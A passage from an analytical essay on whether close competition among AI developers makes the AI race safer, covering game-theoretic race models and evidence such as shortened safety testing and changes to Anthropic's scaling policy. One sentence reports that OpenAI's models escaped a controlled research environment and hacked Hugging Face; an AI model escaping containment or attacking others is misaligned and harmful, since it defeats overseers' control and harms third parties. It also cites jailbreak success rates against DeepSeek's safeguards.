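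Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not regard their case as conclusive. For example, AI might make cyber defenses much stronger and allow a leader to protect its model. On Gan's growth path, a follower three months behind finishes three months after the leader, so the leader's enormous advantage is also brief. Three months is too short to build a large fleet of drones, but it might be long enough to disable a rival's data centers in a cyberattack and make the lead last. The case for a decisive advantage is therefore much stronger if a leader could win mainly with software, and nobody yet knows whether that is possible.

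The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues more simply that nobody will win, because companies that rely on large language models have no technical secret that can keep competitors away for long. In July 2026 he wrote in *China has all but caught up* that the United States and China were heading for a tie, as he had predicted in January 2025. The title overstates how close they were, since American models were still well ahead on harder tests that month. Marcus may be right that imitators tend to catch up with today's technology, but, like Sacks, he is extrapolating from a period in which people still did most of the research.

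### Prices and access

The economic benefits of parity are easier to see. A company can't charge much more than its rivals if their products are almost as good. Kimi K3 cost roughly 40 percent less than the American models it beat in some of Arena's rankings, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Sacks's earlier figures for open models imply much larger savings, with most of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost. He gave no source for them, and the buyer would have to accept a weaker model to get those savings.

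Neither figure shows that competition has made a given capability cheaper over time. Testing that would require tracking the price of the same performance from year to year and separating the effect of rivalry from the effects of better chips and more efficient software. Even a monopolist would normally lower its price a little when its costs fell. Standard economics gives good reason to expect competition to force a company to pass on more of the savings, but comparing two models on one day can't show how much more.

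Marcus thinks competition could make the business unprofitable. He wrote that K3 might ruin OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public, because customers with enough hardware could run a comparable model for free. Their revenue has held up so far. Parekh estimated in November that Anthropic's was running at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. But these figures don't show whether either company is profitable. If a price war did bankrupt some of the leading companies, the industry would become more concentrated, which close competition was supposed to prevent.

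Besides their low price, open-weight models let a company keep its data private by running them on its own machines, and the developer can't later take them away. Sacks has defended American companies that build on open Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives his examples, the AI company Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor. Both trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on their own data, so neither had to pay to train a frontier model from scratch. For a small company, this may matter more than whether OpenAI or Anthropic leads.

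The benefits are still uneven. Few people own the hardware needed to run a model as large as K3, so most users of open models will rent computing power. They can choose among suppliers, which users of closed models often can't, but chip owners will keep much of their influence.

### More holders of dangerous capabilities

Close competition also gives more companies dangerous capabilities. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, every company with such a model has to prevent theft and misuse, because an attacker needs only one of them to fail. Everyone's safety therefore depends most on the least careful company.

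Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. Four of them each have a 95 percent chance of keeping their model out of criminal hands for a year, and the fifth has a 50 percent chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 41 percent. Raising the four careful companies to 99 percent would increase this only to 48 percent, while raising the careless one to 95 percent would increase it to 77 percent. If only one careful company had such a model, the chance would be 95 percent.

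A monopoly would be safer only if the monopolist were careful, and leading does not make a company careful. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Competition at least lets customers switch to another company after such a failure, but it doesn't protect third parties, who may be harmed by a model they never chose to use.

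Open weights are the extreme case, because the developer deliberately gives up control of the model. American regulators cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that satisfactory protection against most of the major risks requires several or all of the relevant developers to adopt safety measures. As more developers reach the frontier, more of them have to be persuaded to do so.

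Sacks himself has pointed to this danger. In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had found old flaws in software, he said that the "real issue" was not what American companies did. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he predicted that Chinese models, and models anyone else might train, would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months. Two months later, K3 completed one full network attack in tests, which suggests that he was at least partly right. His prediction is hard to reconcile with the view that a narrow gap is simply good news.

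His answer was to find and repair vulnerable software before the capabilities spread. Supporters of open models add that defenders can use them too. In July 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published an open letter arguing that wide distribution strengthens both competitiveness and defence. Nvidia, Meta and IBM signed it, and OpenAI and Google joined later, but Anthropic did not, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). The argument is reasonable for software, because a defender with a good model can find and fix flaws. It works best if defenders get the model first, but publishing a model gives attackers access at the same time. A large bank may repair its systems within days of a warning, while a small hospital may take months. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a software update cannot make people immune.

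### Sacks on China

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Sacks called it "concerning" and noted that it was "scoring at or near the frontier" on some benchmarks. He blamed bans on new data centers and proposals for the government to approve models before their release. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote. Fortune (2026) reported that he also attacked American companies' guardrails that weekend, complaining of "woke lobotomized models" and saying that Anthropic made the country less competitive. The word "woke" suggests that he was thinking more of political restrictions than of protection against accidents. Even so, a prominent adviser responded to a close rival by arguing for fewer restrictions.

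In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that excessive regulation was the cause. He suggested that the United States consider working with China instead.

Sacks had expressed concern about China before. While at the White House, he said Chinese models were only three to six months behind, according to the technology site Wccftech. At Davos in January 2026, he worried that the United States could lose the race if its states passed 1,200 different AI laws (Fortune, 2026). In June, he put the American lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

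Wanting American companies to be evenly matched is consistent with wanting all of them to be ahead of China. Sacks praised competition in August 2025 partly because it would help America win, and he never said that parity between the two countries would be good. He could add that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one because China's government is authoritarian. Many people who dislike monopolies at home would accept that argument.

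The reasons Sacks gave in August 2025 are harder to confine to American companies. If nobody can build a lasting lead because followers keep overtaking leaders, then the United States could recover from falling six months behind China, just as Google could recover from falling behind OpenAI, and it would be odd to insist that every month counts. But if every month does count because a small lead could become permanent, then the danger Sacks dismissed in 2025 is real, and the closeness of American companies offers little comfort. Srinivasan's balance of power among "many factions" would also seem more secure with a strong Chinese faction in it.

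Sacks could avoid this problem by saying that the race is an ordinary contest for customers, influence and military strength. Countries can lose such contests gradually, without a takeoff, and months can matter because customers often stay with the supplier they chose first. That would reconcile his statements about China with those about American companies. But a short delay for safety would then do fairly little harm, and he could no longer treat falling a few months behind as a disaster.

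Sacks's position in September was harder to reconcile. On the 13th he told OpenAI and Anthropic that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should do so without waiting for permission. The next day he told CBS News that China would "race ahead" if the United States paused all development (Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). A voluntary slowdown by two companies is milder than a complete pause, and Sacks also has other reasons for opposing government control. But if those two companies are the American frontier, as he says they are, a voluntary slowdown would help China catch up as much as one imposed by the government.

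## How the size of a lead affects investment in safety

When rivals are nearly level, a small cut in safety work can decide who wins, even if near-parity also lowers the stakes, as Sacks argues. In most mathematical models of the trade-off between safety and speed, parity makes a race more dangerous. The size of the effect depends on how much luck matters, how bad a disaster would be, and whether the losing side can cause one too.

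### The gap divided by the stakes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

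A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e measures the stakes (Armstrong and colleagues call it enmity). A team does not care who wins safely when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses a safety level s. To overtake, the follower has to make up the whole gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, with a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower stops wanting to overtake when the two payoffs are equal:

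s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader's safety level equals the gap divided by the stakes, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose more safety, the follower would gain by overtaking, and if the leader chose less, it would run a needless risk. The follower never wins, but the threat that it might determines how careful the leader can be.

With a gap of 0.1 and stakes of 1, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Halving the gap alone would cut safety to 0.05, while halving the stakes alone would raise it to 0.2. Halving both would leave it at 0.1. Narrowing the gap therefore makes this race more dangerous unless it also lowers the stakes in proportion. If the teams are exactly level, they take no precautions unless they do not care at all who wins.

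A gap of 1 is the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Suppose full precautions take ten months. A company two months ahead of a domestic rival then has a gap of 0.2, and if the stakes are 0.3, its safety level is about 0.67. A country seven months ahead of an adversary has a gap of 0.7, and if the stakes are 1, its safety level is 0.7. The company is almost as careful as the country despite its much smaller lead, because it has less to fear from losing. Nobody has measured the stakes or the cost of full precautions, so these numbers are only illustrative.

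### Why knowing that a race is close can be harmful

Armstrong and colleagues also ask how much the teams' knowledge matters. They assume each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when the maximum is 2 and the stakes are 1.

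| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% (1/3) | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% (5/12) | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about either team's capability take full precautions, because the extra chance of winning from cutting corners doesn't outweigh the extra risk. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak but is careful if it is strong, because it then expects to win. The winner is therefore reckless only when both teams are weak, which is rare. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if their capabilities are close. In this example, the winner's safety level is below 0.1 in about 1 percent of races when capabilities are private and about 10 percent when they are public.

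Public knowledge of capabilities also has a benefit, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can invest more in safety. This benefit can outweigh the harm when the stakes are lower and capability matters less. With stakes of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if capabilities are public and 78 percent if they are private. AI companies are between the two cases, since they publish benchmark scores but keep unreleased models hidden.

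Adding teams usually increases the danger because the top two are then likely to be closer together. With five teams, the average gap between the top two is half what it is with two teams. This counts against Sacks's argument that five competing companies are safer than one or two. Even if the stakes were half as high with five teams as with two, the risk when capabilities are public would be 45 percent, compared with 42 percent for two teams.

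### Luck and the loser's own risks

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one state's score is k₁ and the other's is k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead in score improves the chance of winning. A state 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time if m is 6 and about 88 percent if m is 20.

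Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck matters less, because cutting corners then does more to help a state win. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In one example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, it is more dangerous only when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. Below that level, luck matters enough that even rivals who know they are close have little to gain by cutting corners.

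Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing its own system. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas and the earlier ones, when capabilities are public and the stakes are 1. In the two columns with luck, m is 6.

| Gap | No luck | Luck | Luck, with the loser responsible for half the safety |
|---|---|---|---|
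| 0 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 66% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 52% | 79% |
| 1 | 0 | 19% | 61% |

Luck makes parity less dangerous, because a state that cuts corners can still lose. Two equal states each choose a safety level of 2/(m × e), capped at 1. Here, that level is about 0.33. Luck also makes a large lead less safe, because a careless follower sometimes wins. With a gap of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.58 while the follower's falls to 0.23.

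The last column probably resembles frontier AI most closely, since a company that comes second still has a powerful model. In this case, a gap of 0.1 does not reduce the danger, and a gap of 0.5 reduces it only slightly. This is partly because each state bears the full slowdown from its own precautions, while the overall risk also depends on its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to funding a public good, where everyone is tempted to contribute too little.

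They illustrate their results with historical races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. This example shows that a state can hurry to build missiles because of an imaginary gap, but it doesn't show whether the hurry affected the precautions taken.

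The atomic bomb is a closer comparison. Around 1939, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. As Americans became more confident that a bomb would work, they kept their research secret and put more money into it. They went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States also entered the war during this period, so the change could reflect higher stakes as well as greater decisiveness.

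A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the stakes are high and the follower is fairly capable, it deploys an unsafe version because it might otherwise lose. As it catches up, it has less reason to do so, and the shared risk falls. If the stakes are moderate or the follower is weak, the follower waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

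China is a capable follower, so whether narrowing the gap with the United States would reduce the danger depends partly on how much China fears losing. If it fears American domination, it could be more dangerous six months behind than level with the United States. The earlier table shows a milder version of this effect. In that model, the follower becomes less careful as the gap grows, but the leader's extra caution more than makes up for it.

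### A leader that pauses while its follower races

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and the winner takes everything, two equal states both race if a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe win is good and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 in their formulas). If one state instead leads by a capability gap of 0.3, it has a 95 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. Against a racing follower, the leader's expected payoff is 0.66 if it races and 0.79 if it pauses, because pausing avoids most of the risk and still leaves it an 82 percent chance of winning. The leader therefore pauses. The follower races, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent and its payoff from 0.05 to 0.13. The chance of catastrophe is then under 3 percent, because a catastrophe can happen only if the follower wins.

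In this example, the leader pauses only if its chance of winning an equal contest is at least about 90 percent. With a smaller lead, both states race and the risk of catastrophe stays at 15 percent.

The table shows how the outcome changes when the states regard a catastrophe as worse. The percentages are the chance of catastrophe.

| How bad a catastrophe is (a safe win = 1) | Equal states | One state leads by 0.3 |
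|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race (15%) | Leader pauses, follower races (3%) |
| 3 | Both race (15%) or both pause (0) | Leader pauses, follower races (3%) |
| 5 | Both race (15%) or both pause (0) | Both pause (0) |

The middle row shows that a lead can also remove the chance of a mutual pause. Equal states would face a trust dilemma, so they might pause together if they trusted each other enough. A follower would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause, because it would probably lose otherwise. So parity would be safer than a lead only if equal states paused together more than about 82 percent of the time.

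### Preemption between equals

Equal rivals may also fear that the other will deploy first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that are deciding whether to deploy AGI. The AGI has a value V, costs I to deploy and works safely with probability π. If it fails, each state suffers a loss D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- for the state that deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
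- for the other state: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better than letting the rival do it whenever V is greater than I/π. If π is 0.8 and I is 10, that threshold is 12.5, whether each state would lose 100 or 1,000 in a disaster.

The deploying state expects to gain overall only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The threshold is 37.5 when D is 100 and 262.5 when D is 1,000. In part of the range below this threshold, which Tan calls the "suicide region", a state would deploy at an expected loss to stop its rival from deploying first. A worse potential disaster enlarges this region, so the danger does not deter either state.

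This result depends on the assumption that one state will deploy. If V is 20 and D is 100, the state that deploys expects −14 and the other expects −20, but both get 0 if neither deploys. Deploying therefore makes sense only for a state that expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't. The size of the disaster greatly affects how much both would gain if neither deployed, but not whether it is better to go first or second. Tan assumes that the race is already under way, so waiting only lets the rival go first. If the states could still stop, their problem would resemble a trust dilemma.

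The pressure is greater if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a state believes that its own AGI would work safely 80 percent of the time and its rival's only 70 percent. With D at 100, going first seems to prevent an expected loss of 10, which equals the cost of deploying, so the state would deploy even if the AGI were worth almost nothing. Two evenly matched rivals could both reason this way, although at least one of them would be wrong. Tan cites Amodei and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, as having justified competing at the frontier on similar grounds.

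A visible lead might relieve the pressure to deploy early for a while. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring showed the rival was far from being able to deploy, the leader could wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself. But late in the race, the same monitoring could show a follower that the leader was about to finish, and the follower might panic and deploy an unsafe system first.

### Races for patents

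Economists studied similar questions in patent races long before they studied AI. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that rivals try hardest when they are level. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 that a follower may give up if it has little chance of overtaking the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a more recent model by Bimpikis and colleagues in which a competitor may also give up when it learns it is far behind.

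These findings suggest that parity makes a race faster, but they do not show that it makes the race less safe. A company that hires more researchers because a rival is close could hire safety researchers too. In an ordinary patent race, the extra effort may be welcome because the invention arrives sooner. That effort becomes dangerous in an AI race if the company takes the staff and computing power for it from safety work, or finishes before anyone knows how to make the system safe.

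The patent models also help explain when a distant follower will keep racing. Effort costs money in these models, so a follower with a 5 percent chance of winning may decide the race is not worth the expense. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing adds a risk of catastrophe but no extra expense, so the follower keeps racing. Training a frontier model is expensive, so it is more plausible that a weak company would drop out. A government that fears domination, however, might spend almost any amount to continue.

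Equal rivals do not always rush. Tan describes a finding by Weeds that competitors may both delay when a technology is uncertain enough. In an ordinary research race, a company that waits can avoid the cost of a failed project. Waiting protects a company less in an AI race, because the company would also suffer from a disaster that its rival caused.

### Sharing the winner's gains

One way to lower the stakes without changing the gap is to promise the losers part of the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Before the race ends, every company agrees that the winner will give a share τ of its profits to good causes. Let d be how bad the companies consider these donations, from 0 (as good as winning the money themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The promise then multiplies the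 stakes by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

If the companies pledge half the prize to causes they value fully, the stakes fall by half. With a gap of 0.1 and original stakes of 1, the leader's safety level rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Full safety would require them to pledge 90 percent.

A 90 percent pledge could still benefit the leader. Without it, the leader has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.1. With it, the leader wins safely and its payoff is 1, because it values the donations as much as its own profits. If it valued donated money only 60 percent as much as its own, it would need to pledge about 94 percent for full safety, but its payoff would still be about 0.63. Near-equals therefore have the most to gain from sharing, because their race is the most dangerous without a pledge.

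Sharing also helps in the preemption model. In the example with a deployment cost of 10 and a potential loss of 100, giving the second state 40 percent of the AGI's value would eliminate the suicide region. Tan also proposes that any company or state that deploys an uncertified system should forfeit a large deposit. Only the deployer would bear that loss, so it would not cancel out.

The main difficulty is enforcing the promise. Bova and colleagues find that companies would seldom want to leave the agreement as they learned who was ahead. But they acknowledge that a company that had already won might be powerful enough to ignore the courts. Enforcement would be even harder between states. Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner can divide the prize. Profits are easy to divide, but a state that fears military domination would want a share of the power itself, or some assurance that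 the winner would not use it.

### Where the models may fail

Most of these models have a single finish line. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the race ends when one state develops superintelligence, although they note that the loser might continue and build its own. In practice, a company that loses one round can win the next, which lowers the stakes of any one release. But this also means that several companies will have dangerous systems, and a modest lead then does little to reduce the risk.

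The parties also usually choose their safety level only once. Real companies can watch their rivals and adjust, as the parties can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A leader could take full precautions while the follower was far behind and cut them only if the follower came close. Roussel and colleagues also leave out the option of continuing more carefully instead of pausing completely. They suspect this would be the best choice in a narrow range of circumstances.

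Whether lower stakes can make up for a smaller gap depends on how dangerous it is to ignore safety. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If the chance were only 10 percent and the gap were 0.1, a follower would be willing to drop every precaution to win, even with stakes of only 0.5. The leader could then choose a safety level no higher than 0.1, the same as with stakes of 1. The stakes would have to fall to about 0.01 before the leader could be more careful. The chance of disaster would be about 9 percent, much lower than in the original model, but halving the stakes would not reduce it further.

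This weakens the argument that parity makes a race safer by lowering the stakes. Rivals who think cutting corners on safety is only slightly risky will do it even if their fear of losing is moderate. Lower stakes help more if the rivals also regard a disaster as far worse than losing.

All these results could change if safety work slowed development less. If full precautions slowed a team only half as much, a leader 0.1 ahead in the original model with stakes of 1 would choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.1. If they did not slow it at all, even equal teams would choose full safety. Some safety work may even speed up development, for example by making a model more reliable and so easier to build on. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit Stafford and his co-authors with showing that safety work and research progress can complement each other.

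However, better safety methods do not always make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that states respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it. If states have avoided the most powerful version of a technology because it was too dangerous, making that version somewhat safer may lead them to use it, which can raise the total risk.

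## Evidence that close competition weakened safety work

Most of the models of AI races predict that close rivals will cut safety work. Since January 2025, several AI companies have shortened tests, published safety reports late or weakened their safety promises. The clearest sign that rivals affect these decisions is that OpenAI and Anthropic have both added provisions about competitors to their safety policies. The evidence linking the shorter tests and late reports to a rival is mostly their timing.

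### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, after speaking to eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (Investing.com, 2025) adds that testers had fewer resources and their work was less thorough. Testers had six months to test GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2025 they sometimes had less than a week, which one current tester called "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

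City AM connected the cuts to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. The timing fits, because Google had taken the top score on Epoch AI's index in March and OpenAI took it back with o3 in April. OpenAI probably had a clearer lead over other American companies when it released GPT-4. But showing that a rival caused the cuts would require more specific evidence, such as a testing schedule that a manager shortened after a competitor's release.

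OpenAI gave a technical reason for testing faster. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on severe risks, the company wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training. It was therefore releasing them more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up. If the automated results were unclear, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, could ask for a deeper study, which might include laboratory trials or attacks on the model by outside experts.

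A few days may be enough to test a small update to a model that testers already know well. But the people who spoke to the Financial Times said testing had become worse as well as quicker, and automation does not explain why testers would have fewer resources. Their account is fairly good evidence that safety work shrank, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

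OpenAI published the new framework four days after the Financial Times story. The framework normally requires OpenAI to put strong safeguards on any model with "High" capabilities, meaning that the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of risk.

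OpenAI set conditions on this adjustment: it must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. The company repeated these conditions in its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

The clause makes sense if safeguards on one model do little good once criminals can use another model. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 999 of every 1,000 people who want help with a weapon. If a rival then publishes an equally capable model as open weights, all 999 can use that model instead. OpenAI's safeguards would still inconvenience honest users, such as biologists, but would hardly reduce the danger.

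However, every company can reason this way. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but a company with strict safeguards could loosen them a great deal and still be more careful than one with almost none. If all developers adopted the same clause, the least careful one would set the minimum for the rest.

The clause could give OpenAI grounds to relax its safeguards if any competitor, even one a year behind, released a dangerous model without protection. A close rival that was as careful as OpenAI would not trigger it. Near-parity matters indirectly, because such a release is more likely when more companies are near the frontier.

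Even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other developers' models already create in judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to announce adjustments made under the clause but not this routine judgment, so a rival's carelessness could influence a release without an announcement.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the framework came shortly after the reports of shorter testing. But the clause only permits a future change, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI lowered any safeguard in 2025. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks it tracks, a change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI gave a different reason for this change, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of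 severe harm and that society as a whole would have to deal with it.

### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing its dangers and how they tested it. Three models released in 2025 had no such card at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

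Google called its March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Neither company cited competition in its explanation. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each set a record on Epoch AI's index on release, and a company about to take the lead has a strong reason to release quickly. GPT-4.1 does not fit this pattern, because it was not OpenAI's most capable model.

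A late report is also less serious than a missing test. A company may test a model thoroughly but be slow to write up the results. This still does harm, because outsiders cannot check its work until many people are already using the model.

### DeepSeek's safeguards and the ratings of companies

In September 2025 CAISI published tests of DeepSeek's safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

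Some of the models predict that a follower will have weak safeguards, as DeepSeek did. But DeepSeek's safeguards may have been weak for other reasons, such as a small safety staff or little experience with jailbreaks. Blaming the race would require evidence that DeepSeek had planned stronger safeguards and dropped them to catch up.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices. The table shows some grades from the two editions of its AI Safety Index published in 2025.

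| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | D− |

While competition was close, three companies' grades improved and only Meta's fell, so these grades do not show a general decline. However, changes this small may reflect the graders' methods more than the companies' conduct.

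The differences between companies are more informative. In July xAI held the record on Epoch AI's index and received a D, while Anthropic, which set no records that year, received a C+. American companies under broadly similar competitive pressure behaved very differently, so their leaders' choices must matter too. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many companies can build powerful AI, the risk depends heavily on how carefully each one trains, tests and protects its models. The grades can't rule out that competition weakened safety work at every company, since each might have scored higher with a comfortable lead.

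### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has explained its changes in more detail than any other company. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy for catastrophic risks, which set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. The policy required Anthropic to pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, counts eleven other companies that later adopted similar frameworks.

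The pledge always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, published in October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest in persuading the US government to act.

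Anthropic also made a smaller change in May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. It stopped requiring these safeguards to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of retreating. Anthropic gave a reason that would apply whether or not a rival was close. It said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's protections, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.

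On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained the pledge to pause.

### The condition about a significant lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and publish a roadmap of safety goals. The most demanding measures became recommendations for the industry, including security strong enough to make it unlikely that a hostile state could steal a model.

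An appendix describes when Anthropic would still delay development. It covers only "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. For AI research, Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. The first two rows of the table summarize the commitments to delay, and the third describes a situation those commitments don't cover.

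| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
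| Competitors are close, and at least one has not shown that it can make that argument | No commitment to delay |

The commitment to delay therefore no longer applies when Anthropic is nearly level with a rival that may be careless. The second commitment becomes harder to trigger as the number of competitors grows, because each must provide strong evidence. With four competitors, each with an independent 70 percent chance of providing it, the chance that all four would do so is 24 percent.

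Anthropic has not said how many months or points make a lead significant. Catch-up time would be the best measure, but it depends partly on rivals' unreleased models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of the policy, concedes that Anthropic can't easily know how capable or well protected those models are. He describes this part of the policy as a signal of the company's intentions more than a solution to the coordination problem.

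The condition may soon matter. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The effect is similar in size to the one in Anthropic's test, although that test uses a different baseline, the pace of 2018–2024. Parekh gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same score that month. With OpenAI so close, Anthropic would have struggled to show that no competitor was about to build a similar model.

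Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause under the policy whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it announced a delay to its next model despite having no clear lead.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

In the policy itself, Anthropic gives competition as the main reason for easing its safety restrictions. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the paused developer could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

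Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement, and only some of them concern rivals. First, its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not clearly shown that the risk was high. Second, American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and the government was doing little about safety. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organization RAND had concluded that the highest level of security was not yet possible and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

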